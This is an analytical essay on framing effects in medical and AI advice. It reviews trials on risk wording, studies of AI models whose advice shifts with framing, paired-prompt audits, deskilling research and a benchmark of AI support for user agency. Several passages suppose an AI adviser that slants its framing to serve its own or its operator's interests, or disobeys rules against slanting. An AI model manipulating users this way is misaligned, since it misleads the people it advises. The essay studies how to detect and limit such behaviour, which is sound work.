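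Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, bars Claude from creating false impressions, including through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. It also bars persuasion techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases. On contested questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, so long as it does not mislead. That exception seems sensible, since a good doctor does the same with a frightened patient, but it means that emphasis alone does not show a violation.

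Both documents rely mainly on the ban on exploiting frames. Neither prescribes a format for risks, so a chatbot that says only "90% survive" has not clearly broken either one. Both are the companies' own statements of how they want their models to behave, and training a model to follow them does not guarantee that it will.

The European Union's AI Act is a law, with fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. To fall under its general ban on manipulation, a system must meet all of these conditions:

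1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Most framing would probably escape this ban. The persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment arguably met the third condition, but choosing the wrong novel does not cause significant harm. A hospital chatbot that quoted only survival rates might cause such harm if it persuaded a patient to have an unnecessary operation. A court would still have to decide whether a true and ordinary statement can be purposefully manipulative, and a framing gap cannot show whether the patient suing would have chosen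 differently.

So the rules precise enough to check cover mainly medical numbers, and the rules that cover AI advisers leave a great deal to interpretation.

### What prescribed wording does for patients

Carling and colleagues ran their trial with the Norwegian Broadcasting Company, and 1,528 viewers of a television health programme completed it on a website. They imagined being the 40-year-old man and rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to avoid each of heart attacks and strokes, the medication's side effects, and the inconvenience of taking it. The researchers subtracted the ratings for side effects and inconvenience from the rating for heart attacks and strokes to get a rough score for how strongly each person's values favoured the tablet.

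They then randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the information and asked whether they would take the tablet. Afterwards, everybody saw all the wordings and fuller information about high blood pressure, then decided again.

| What people had read | Would take the tablet |
|---|---|
| How many stay well over ten years (930 without the tablet, 944 with it) | 55.9% |
| How many fall ill over ten years (70 without, 56 with) | 66.4% |
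| How many fall ill each year (7 without, 5 to 6 with) | 62.8% |
| No figures | 80.3% |
| All three wordings and fuller information (everybody, second decision) | 46.9% |

The framing gap between the two ten-year wordings is 10.5 points. Carling and colleagues suggest that a fall from 70 to 56 looks larger than a rise from 930 to 944, although both differences are 14. They had expected the reverse, because under prospect theory people should prefer a protective measure when they read about gains. A rule-maker therefore can't tell from theory alone which way each wording will push patients.

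Unusually, this trial measured whether people's decisions fit their own values. Among people with scores in the middle of the range, a statistical model predicts that 57% would take the tablet after reading how many stay well, and 69% after reading how many fall ill. The wording would therefore change the decisions of about 12 in 100 people with the same values. After the fuller information, the predicted share taking the tablet was 48%.

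Carling and colleagues conclude that a single wording may lead people to choose against their own values. Their caution is justified, because they treat the second, better-informed decision as the best guide to what people want, and their values score is crude, giving side effects and inconvenience equal weight. People's values also predicted their choices about equally well under every wording, so the frames shifted choices in the same direction for people with all kinds of values, without making them ignore those values.

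The row for people who saw no figures matters more for rule-making. Four in five of them would have taken the tablet, apparently because they assumed it did more than it does. Giving any of the three sets of figures lowered that share by 14 to 24 percentage points, more than the difference between the two ten-year wordings. A rule that makes advisers give absolute numbers could do more good than a rule about which of two equivalent numbers to give. The trial is limited because its volunteers were imagining the decision, 59% of them had been to university, and 54% of the people who started the study did not finish it.

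Evidence from cancer care supports the same priority. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (Van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 28 studies of how doctors can describe treatments. In two well-conducted trials, people judged the risk of side effects more accurately from numbers than from words, though the tests may have favoured people who had seen numbers. In another study, people imagined having a small kidney tumour. Those who read a description in words alone were more likely to want to see a surgeon, and more confident that they had understood, than those who also got numbers and a diagram. Patients' confidence that they have understood is therefore a poor test of whether a format works.

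Van de Water and colleagues also conclude that framing affects treatment choices, but they could not establish a general direction for the effect. The three studies that compared survival wording with death wording were all of low quality. In the best-conducted study of framing and treatment choice, people chose between amputating a damaged limb and saving it. More people chose amputation when they read that a saved limb works less well than a healthy one than when they read that it works better than an amputation. Both statements can be true because they compare the saved limb with different things. A rule about denominators would not have prevented this effect, so a good format also has to specify what the adviser compares each treatment with.

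Other details of format seem to matter less. Buljan and colleagues gave 91 first-year medical students in Croatia three Cochrane summaries each. Some students read that a treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people, and others that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10. The wording made no reliable difference to how well they understood the summaries, how effective they thought the treatments were, or how willing they were to use them. The trial was designed to detect a difference of two points on a ten-point scale, so it could have missed smaller effects, and medical students are more comfortable with numbers than most patients. In a second trial, with 245 patients and students, people understood percentages and natural frequencies equally well. That trial gives no reason to enforce Cochrane's preference for "4 out of 10" over "40%", though the preference may do no harm.

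The evidence for showing people more than one wording is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Carling and colleagues recommend it, but their participants also got fuller information at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two changed their minds. The first wording also still affected choices after participants had seen everything. Of those who had first read about men staying well, 40% would take the tablet, against 46% of those who had first read about men falling ill. In one older cancer study, people who saw both survival and death rates chose much like people who saw survival rates alone. In another, showing four formats together removed the differences in choice that single formats had produced, but people found the combination more confusing. Van de Water and colleagues rate both studies as low quality.

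### When the adviser also makes a recommendation

An adviser can also tell people what to choose. In laboratory experiments published in 2001, Druckman told some participants which political party backed each option in problems like the disease problem. Framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people had advice from a source they trusted. Someone who knows which programme her own party supports has a reason to pick it whether the problem describes lives saved or deaths.

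Framing experiments in which people get no advice may therefore exaggerate how much wording matters in ordinary life, where patients can ask their doctor what she would do. But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean people are judging more independently, because they may just be following the party. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the adviser knows the person's values and whether the adviser has a stake in the answer.

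It also depends on whether the recommendation itself stays the same when the wording changes. With AI advisers, it often doesn't.

### Whether AI advisers can keep to such rules

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious decision about health, money, education, work or legal rights. Each gave a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, worded as a gain ("a 60% chance of a favourable outcome") or as a loss ("a 40% chance of not achieving it"). Two people checked that the versions of each scenario were equivalent. Seven AI models then advised the user "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

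The advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Outright reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", and in 92% of them the loss wording moved the answer from "uncertain" to no or from yes to "uncertain". The share of cases in which the advice changed ranged from about 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to 63% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do better.

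The adviser's answers also passed the frame back to the user. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They judged that the answers to loss-worded questions presented the action as riskier and told the user more firmly what to do.

These results may not breach OpenAI's clause about phrasing. The models were told the probability, and the clause protects the factual part of an answer, while "uncertain" or "no" is a judgment. But a patient who gets different advice because she asked about failure instead of success will hardly care whether the facts or the judgment changed, which suggests that the clause is too narrow.

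Zhang and colleagues then tested two remedies on a smaller set of 32 scenarios and three models, with the questions reworded to sound like conversation. Without a remedy, the advice changed in 34.2% of cases. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and reason from them lowered this to 22.8%, and stating both probabilities in the question lowered it to 6.7%. The advice changed 7.1% of the time when the researchers repeated the same question word for word, so stating both probabilities removed roughly all of the measurable effect.

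The difference between the remedies matters for how to write a rule, because a company could comply with "restate a loaded question" either by telling its model to be careful or by adding software that converts every probability into a standard form before the model answers. On this evidence, the software works much better. The second remedy is a version of showing both wordings, which has a mixed record with people, but AI models may respond to it better than people do.

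Emphasis is harder to correct. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 24,000 dilemmas in medicine, law, morality and personal life while trying to keep the facts the same. Some rewritings brought out different values, for example by changing "a post with harmful ideology" to "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Others stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or made them more vivid. These are mostly emphasis frames, because "unsafe" and "contested" do not imply each other.

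Across three small open models, the rewritings changed 21.9% to 32.3% of decisions. These figures overstate the effect of framing, because paraphrasing a dilemma changed 11% to 23% of decisions by itself, depending on the model and the type of framing it was compared with. Rewritings that brought out different values had a clear effect beyond this, adding 15 to 26 percentage points, but vivid language added nothing. Hwang and colleagues also aimed each rewriting at the option the model had not chosen, so they measured how easily someone can push a model to change its decision. Users who are not trying to do this might change fewer decisions.

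Instructing the models to be objective made matters worse. Their decisions then changed in 51% to 53% of cases, about as often as if they had chosen between the two options at random. Zhang and colleagues' instruction, by contrast, had modest success. One explanation is that a model can look past a probability frame by subtracting from 100, but has no such calculation for looking past "harmful ideology". Another is that the models Hwang and colleagues tested were much smaller.

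Hwang and colleagues' own remedy, VALIGN, reduced the rate to between 13% and 21%. It prompts the model to step back from the presentation and follow its core values. It then adjusts the model's internal calculations, adding a signal extracted from the model's description of its own values and removing the signals that respond most to urgency and vividness. This adjustment requires access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital that rents a chatbot could not make it. More seriously, the method makes decisions steadier by tying them to the model's values, so an adviser using it could give every patient the same answer whatever the patient cares about.

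In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested restating the question, but for stereotypes rather than advice. With DeFrame, a model answers a question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, writes itself a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. The main test used questions about which of two people from different social groups fits a description, when the text gives no way of knowing. Lim and colleagues measured the difference in bias between answers to positive and negative wordings. Averaged over eight models, DeFrame cut that difference by 92% and the overall bias by 93%.

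Other instructions to be fair often reduced the bias without closing the gap between wordings, so an adviser can become less biased on average and remain just as easy to frame. DeFrame did less well when models wrote free answers to loaded requests. In one model that the researchers examined step by step, the difference between wordings fell by just under half. Unusually, the correct answer in the main test was always "unknown", so a model could get a perfect score by never committing itself, which would make it of little use as an adviser. DeFrame also takes four calls to the model for every question, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

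All these studies measured the AI system's consistency. They did not measure whether people judge better after getting the corrected advice, and an experiment on news headlines gives reason not to assume they do. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini soften ten opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC by swapping emotive words for milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack". The 176 American conservatives in the main sample rated the softened headlines as no less biased, no more trustworthy and no more complete than the originals. Their trustworthiness ratings rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

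The researchers also gave o3-mini each reader's age, gender, race and attitudes and asked it to answer as that reader would. The simulated readers rated the softened headlines 0.27 points more trustworthy, and five other OpenAI models also predicted clear benefits. A company that tested its framing rules on simulated users would therefore have concluded that they worked.

In a second experiment, o3-mini could restructure whole sentences. It changed an accusation that a policy "is a license to discriminate" into a report that others "viewed" the policy as permitting discrimination. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not trust them less, although three of the six models had predicted that liberals would object. But o3-mini had been instructed to match a conservative style of communication, so it replaced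 one frame with another that suited the audience. The experiment shows that AI rewriting can win readers' trust, but not whether that trust is warranted, and an adviser with something to sell could use the same technique.

### Checking an adviser with paired prompts

Zhang and colleagues' method can also serve as an audit. A regulator, a hospital or the company itself can check an AI adviser in four steps:

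1. Write a set of questions, each in two versions that state the same facts in equivalent ways.
2. Put the two versions to the adviser in separate conversations, so that it can't match its second answer to its first.
3. Put one version to the adviser twice, to see how often its answers vary when the wording doesn't.
4. Count how often the advice changes between versions, and compare this with how often it changes between repeats.

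Suppose an auditor writes 100 questions about whether to have an operation. One version of each gives the survival rate and the other gives the death rate. The results might look like this:

| | Death wording: recommends surgery | Death wording: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival wording: recommends surgery | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Survival wording: does not | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

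The adviser recommends surgery in 62% of cases under the survival wording and 44% under the death wording, a framing gap of 18 points. Out of 100 cases, it recommends surgery only under the survival wording in 22 and only under the death wording in 4, so the advice changes in 26. If asking the same question twice in the same words changes the advice in 7 cases out of 100, then wording accounts for roughly 19 of the 26 changes.

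The auditor can also check whether the pattern could be luck. If the wording made no difference, the 26 changes should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 2,000 audits.

This audit checks whether the framing of a user's question influences the adviser. To check whether the adviser frames its answers to suit its own interests, the auditor would keep the question fixed and vary those interests. She could tell the adviser in half of the conversations that it works for the hospital that would perform the operation, and in the other half that it works for an independent charity. If it quotes survival rates far more often when it works for the hospital, it is probably exploiting frames. This test would make the vaguest of the five rules measurable.

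An adviser can pass the audit and still give bad advice. One that recommends surgery in all 100 cases under both wordings has a framing gap of zero, and so does one that always says "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since most of their scenarios have no agreed correct answer. An auditor can partly guard against this by adding pairs in which the facts differ, such as a 90% survival rate in one version and 60% in the other, or a patient who dreads surgery and one who doesn't. A good adviser's recommendation should change often within these pairs and rarely between equivalent wordings, which is close to the test of discernment for people.

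Equivalent wordings can still carry information, as Sher and McKenzie showed. A user who asks about her chance of failure may be revealing that she is especially afraid of it, so more cautious advice could be right for her. The audit gives clear results only if each question states the user's priorities, because otherwise the wording may be a clue to them.

Questions about values are the hardest to audit, because there are often no two equivalent wordings to compare. A woman asking whether her father should move into a care home might emphasize his falls in one version of her question and his love of his garden in another. Neither version can be derived from the other, so an adviser who answers them differently may be responding to what she has said matters. It can also be hard to tell whether a small change of wording preserves the meaning. When Feroz and Kunst showed 87 conservatives the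 original and softened headlines side by side, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 24% of cases, although the AI had only replaced words with milder ones.

For such questions, an auditor could list the considerations a balanced answer should cover and count how many the adviser mentions under each version. The care-home list might include safety, cost, loneliness, the daughter's own health and the father's wishes. But whoever draws up the list has to decide what matters in the decision, which is much of what the daughter was asking.

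## What happens to people's own judgment when the adviser does the correcting?

An adviser who must give the daughter a balanced list of considerations also spares her from thinking of them herself. Likewise, a patient whose hospital always states both survival and death rates never has to work out one from the other. If she later goes to a clinic that quotes only the survival rate, she may not notice that the death rate is missing.

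The worry that advisers' corrections undermine people's own judgment contains two claims. The first is that people who always receive corrected frames lose the ability to notice slanted ones, or never develop it. Researchers can test this by removing the help and seeing how people manage alone. The second is that a judgment somebody else has prepared is less a person's own, even when it is correct and her skills are intact. This second claim is philosophical, although evidence bears on parts of it.

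### What people keep after AI fact-checking

The experiment closest to the claim about skill concerns fact-checking. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested an AI system of that name, which gathers evidence about a news claim and assesses it. They asked 961 people in the United States to judge claims such as whether the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson (it had). Participants worked in one of four ways:

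- reading Althea's verdict and the evidence for it (automated help);
- exploring the claim with Althea, choosing which kinds of evidence to see and giving an opinion at each step (a hybrid);
- checking the claim themselves, with whatever websites or tools they normally used (the human-centred version);
- reading unrelated news, as a comparison.

About ten days later, the participants who returned judged five new claims without Althea. All of them except those who had searched for themselves also judged five of the original claims again.

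| What people did | Correct on the day | Correct ten days later, same claims | Correct ten days later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Explored with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both versions of Althea raised accuracy by about 25 points on the day people used them. On new claims ten days later, people who had used either version did neither better nor worse than people who had read unrelated news. Churina and colleagues assigned the three groups at random, so this comparison is fairly solid. The result fits the idea that people fail to build skill when an adviser does the correcting, but it doesn't support the idea that they lose skill they already had.

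Ten days later, people who had explored with Althea still reported using more checking steps than those who had read its verdict, but they were no more accurate. The exploratory version may also have left them less to do than its designers intended. Churina and colleagues describe it as withholding the verdict, yet in their sample conversation Althea gives its own interim decision after the user's first opinion.

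The people who searched for themselves did very well, and Churina and colleagues conclude that only unaided practice builds a lasting skill. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they recruited this group later instead of assigning it at random, and only 46% of it returned for the second session, against 67% to 75% of the others. When they removed the group's top scorers to allow for the extra dropout, its accuracy on new claims fell to between 63% and 67%, which was no longer reliably better than the other groups' accuracy.

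The group's scores are also odd. Those who returned had scored 76% on claims they had just researched, then scored 77% on unfamiliar claims they were supposed to judge without any tool. The news readers found the two sets of claims about equally hard, and practice at searching should not make people as accurate without searching as they were with it. Perhaps this group was already better informed, or some of them looked things up the second time too. Their instructions for the first session also allowed any tool, which could include a chatbot.

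Two smaller studies point in opposite directions. According to Churina and colleagues, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with a persuasive AI system helped people judge news at the time, but that their unaided accuracy had declined four weeks later, mainly at spotting fake items. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished. *Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had used AI advisers to assess social media posts reasoned better and remained more sceptical once they no longer had the advisers. That study had 31 participants, and greater scepticism helps only if people apply it to the right posts.

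### Unaided ability in schools, programming and medicine

Stronger evidence that help can weaken unaided performance comes from mathematics. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults about fifteen fraction problems. Some had a sidebar chatbot that had the solution to each problem. It disappeared without warning before the last three problems, which everyone had to do alone. People who had started with the chatbot solved 57% of these three, compared with 74% for people who never had it.

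Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this first experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the chatbot. So they repeated the experiment with 667 people, using an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically reliable. People who had used the chatbot also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance.

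In the second experiment, the harm seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot:

| How people worked | Share of the group with the chatbot | Correct on the last three problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had the chatbot but reported not using it | 12% | 89% |
| Never had the chatbot | – | 77% |

Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, note that these groups did equally well on the pretest, and infer that the difference came from how people used the tool rather than from the people themselves. But the pretest had only three easy questions, and the table contains evidence against their inference. People who ignored the chatbot did 12 points better than people who never had one, although neither group got any help. Those who ignored it were probably better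 at fractions, or more determined, from the start. If so, some of the people who asked for answers probably started out weaker.

Other randomized experiments found larger losses. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes two of them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. They did better during practice, but scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. But a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance while they had it and neither improved nor worsened it afterwards.

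People's performance with help can also overstate their ability. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI system for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and worse than their results with the AI had predicted. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, though here too the participants chose how much to ask. A hospital could likewise overestimate its patients' understanding if it tested them only while they were looking at a well-designed leaflet.

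Prior skill may also matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite competitions. The data are observational, so perhaps elite programmers use AI differently, or the competitions select people who do.

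The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study at several Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes this as only a signal, because comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them.

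A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their access to an AI system. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
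|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change from the first period to the last in either group. For all the doctors together, the confidence interval runs from an 18% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to an 11% rise, which excludes the fall of about 27% implied by the Polish percentages. But the two studies counted different things, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six.

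Learners' unaided ability therefore often suffers when an AI system supplies the answers. The evidence that AI erodes experts' existing skills is weaker, and nobody yet knows how large these effects are outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled studies can observe learning only on a small scale, while usage data from millions of people show what they produce but not what they have learned.

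### Would the same happen with framing?

None of these studies measured framing. No published experiment seems to have given people corrected frames for weeks and then tested them on slanted ones.

Most people probably don't have much skill to lose. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students were easily swayed by wording, and probably few of them had ever had an adviser correct it for them. Most people also wouldn't learn the skill if advisers stopped correcting, because everyday life provides so little feedback. A patient whose hospital always gives both rates should be compared with one who has followed a series of slanted descriptions without realizing it, and who is not noticeably better prepared for the next one.

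Slanted advice can also bias the judgments people later make alone. Students in Vicente and Matute's study worked with a biased AI system and showed the same bias when they then made judgments without it. If framing has the same effect, a rule requiring balanced wording protects unaided judgment, at least compared with having no rule.

The worry applies more to someone who has just learned to restate percentages and then never needs to. The misinformation studies suggest that such lessons fade unless something refreshes them, and an adviser who always does the restating removes one kind of refresher. But seeing both rates side by side could also refresh the lesson, depending on whether an adviser can teach while advising.

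### Is a corrected judgment still one's own?

Suppose two patients choose surgery. One has compared the death rates and decided that a small risk now is worth taking to avoid months of radiation. The other has accepted her surgeon's word that surgery suits people like her. Surgery is the right choice for both, but most people would say only the first patient has judged for herself.

As Churina and colleagues summarise the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account, people judge responsibly only if they are the source of their own judgments and do more than receive correct conclusions from someone else. Elgin calls this capacity epistemic agency. On this view, a system that hands over a verified answer replaces the user's agency, however accurate the answer is. Knowing the reasons for a decision also helps when the facts change. If a new drug halves the length of radiation treatment, a patient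 who decided against radiation because of its length knows at once that her reason has weakened, while a patient who was only given the answer has to go back and ask.

One reply is that people sometimes judge better when somebody controls what they hear. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this epistemic paternalism. His best-known example is the court that keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. A hospital that bans its doctors from saying a tablet "cuts your risk by a fifth" similarly withholds a true statement because patients tend to misread it.

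Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij took the argument further in a 2013 book. He argues that people overrate their resistance to bias, so those who most need help will not ask for it, and others may sometimes be justified in interfering without their consent. But he would allow this only if it is very likely to leave nobody with a worse grasp of the truth. Some framing rules might not meet that condition, because a fixed format removes the clue patients get from an honest doctor's choice of words and could leave some of them worse informed.

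Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue for teaching people skills instead, through boosts. In their 2017 article on nudging and boosting, they say that a boost needs the person's cooperation, so she has to understand it and can refuse it. Her new skill may also outlast the programme that taught it. And the designer of a boost needs to know much less about what she wants than someone who steers her choice. That last point seems the strongest, because it applies even if the lesson works only moderately well. A course can teach the daughter to ask what an adviser has left out without anyone deciding how much her father's garden matters.

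Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's argument depends on boosts existing for the problem in question. They exist for compound interest, at least with practice and feedback. But the only controlled trial of a boost for framing that tested people weeks later found no gain.

In a 1985 article on what he called epistemic dependence, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to rely on an expert whose reasons one could not follow, as almost everybody does with bridges and vaccines. Keeping one's own judgment can even lead to worse answers. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The doctors would have done much better if they had copied its answers, but this was one trial with written cases, and copying is a good policy only for people who know that the adviser is reliable.

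Relying on an expert also frees attention for other parts of a decision. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish outsourcing routine work, which they consider mostly harmless, from offloading the thinking that produces understanding. Most of their examples come from education, but they also apply the argument to professional work, and the distinction helps with framing too. Turning "90% survive" into "10% die" is routine, and a patient who doesn't have to do it has more time to think about how much she minds a long recovery. Deciding which considerations deserve attention is much closer to the judgment itself.

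The objection about ownership is weak against rules for equivalency framing. A hospital that states both the survival and mortality rates has not decided anything for the patient, and neither wording is more her own than the other. The objection is a serious one against rules for emphasis framing, because an adviser who selects and balances the considerations has done part of the deciding. But without such rules, most people's advisers would still select the considerations.

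### What it costs to leave the correcting to people

People find it tiring to check claims themselves. Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people about fact-checking without their system. Many had given up within five minutes, and one described "too much information with no clear path forward". In the experiment, people rated the session in which the self-search group judged new claims without tools 3.5 out of 5 and the other sessions 4.7 or higher. Churina and colleagues also cite research in which asking people to search online made them more likely to believe false claims.

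Training also tends to reach some people more than others. Those in the self-search group who came back were slightly better educated and richer than those who did not, although these differences could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. People in a poor district who work two jobs are unlikely to finish an hour-long game about bias.

Training doesn't always protect the people it reaches. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. Training can also make people too wary. Americans who read that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party became harder to persuade, even when it presented the majority view of economists.

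### How well AI assistants support the user's own judgment

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether AI assistants leave people in charge of their own decisions. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. The researchers picked six behaviours that should support agency and had an AI model write 500 test messages for each. A second model, OpenAI's o3, scored every reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, a reply loses seven points if it gives the answer to a student who asked only for guidance.

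| What the assistant should do | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 24.2% |
| Respect an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leave an important life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student think without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to become a partner, friend or personal professional | 33.0% |

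Results varied widely by developer and task. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1%. xAI's were the best at correcting false statements but the worst at leaving decisions to the user. On the student questions, the typical reply explained the method step by step but then gave the answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus did best on these, with 62%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 42.9%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

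The test of unusual values is the most relevant to framing, because it comes close to measuring whether advice fits what the person cares about. For instance, a user might say that she cares a great deal about palindromes, then describe a choice between honouring that and earning more money. Sturgeon and colleagues scored whether the assistant helped her act on that value or steered her towards the money. They chose harmless values to avoid triggering the models' safety rules, so the scores may not predict how an assistant treats a patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid surgery.

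The scores also rest on a view about ownership that some users would reject. In the tests about life decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide for her and gives reasons, such as stress. An assistant that declines scores well, but it also overrides her request for what it takes to be her good, which is paternalistic. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their criteria are contestable and ask developers not to treat the scores as a target.

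They also compared o3's scores for 900 of the replies with ratings from 468 people. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This is reassuring about o3, but it also shows how little people agree on what supports a person's agency. Because the users are simulated and each conversation lasts one exchange, the benchmark can't measure whether anyone judges better after months with a high-scoring assistant.

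## Which protection holds up when the adviser is more capable than the user?

An AI assistant could score well on all of Sturgeon and colleagues' tests and still know far more than the person it advises. The capability gap is how far an adviser exceeds its user in knowledge, reasoning and persuasion. Patients have always faced such a gap with their surgeons, but other surgeons understand the same evidence and can object. If an AI system outperformed every human expert, perhaps nobody could check its advice in this way. A wide enough gap threatens both protections, because training depends on the user keeping up with the adviser and rules depend on an enforcer doing so.

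### A model with three numbers

Suppose an adviser's slant would move an unprotected user's view by s points on a 100-point scale. Training removes a share p of that shift. A rule against slanting works differently. If the adviser obeys it, there is no slant, and if the adviser breaks it, the user gets all of it. Let c be the probability that the adviser obeys. The expected shift is then:

- s(1 − p) with training alone;
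- s(1 − c) with a rule alone;
- s(1 − p)(1 − c) with both, provided that training works as well when the adviser breaks the rule as it does in general.

So training beats a rule only when p is larger than c. The size of s affects how much is at stake, but not which protection is better.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments with political chatbots give values for s and p. People who saw no warning moved 8.4 points, and warnings cut that by 48%, to about 4.4 points (8.4 × 0.52). Nobody seems to have measured c for a rule about framing. If the adviser follows the rule 90% of the time, people would move about 0.8 points (8.4 × 0.1). With both protections, they would move about 0.4 points.

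These numbers are only illustrative. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.4 points runs from 0.5 to 16.3, and Orchinik and Rand say it is not a clean causal estimate. The chatbot usually argued against the person's starting position, and every group had a persuasive conversation. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and here that drift would count as persuasion. If 2 of the 8.4 points were drift, which a warning couldn't prevent, the true s would be 6.4 and the warnings would have removed about 63% of it. But the estimate of p may also be too high, because measured in points the warnings removed only 2.1 of the 8.4, which puts p at about 0.25.

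The table shows what happens as the adviser becomes more persuasive and each protection gets weaker. The 13.9 comes from an experiment described below, but the lower values of p and c are invented.

| Situation | s | p | c | Training alone | Rule alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 8.4 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| More persuasive adviser | 13.9 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
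| Training also works half as well | 13.9 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Adviser also obeys only half the time | 13.9 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Adviser obeys one time in ten | 13.9 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 9.5 |

With these values, the rule does better until the adviser breaks it about three times out of four.

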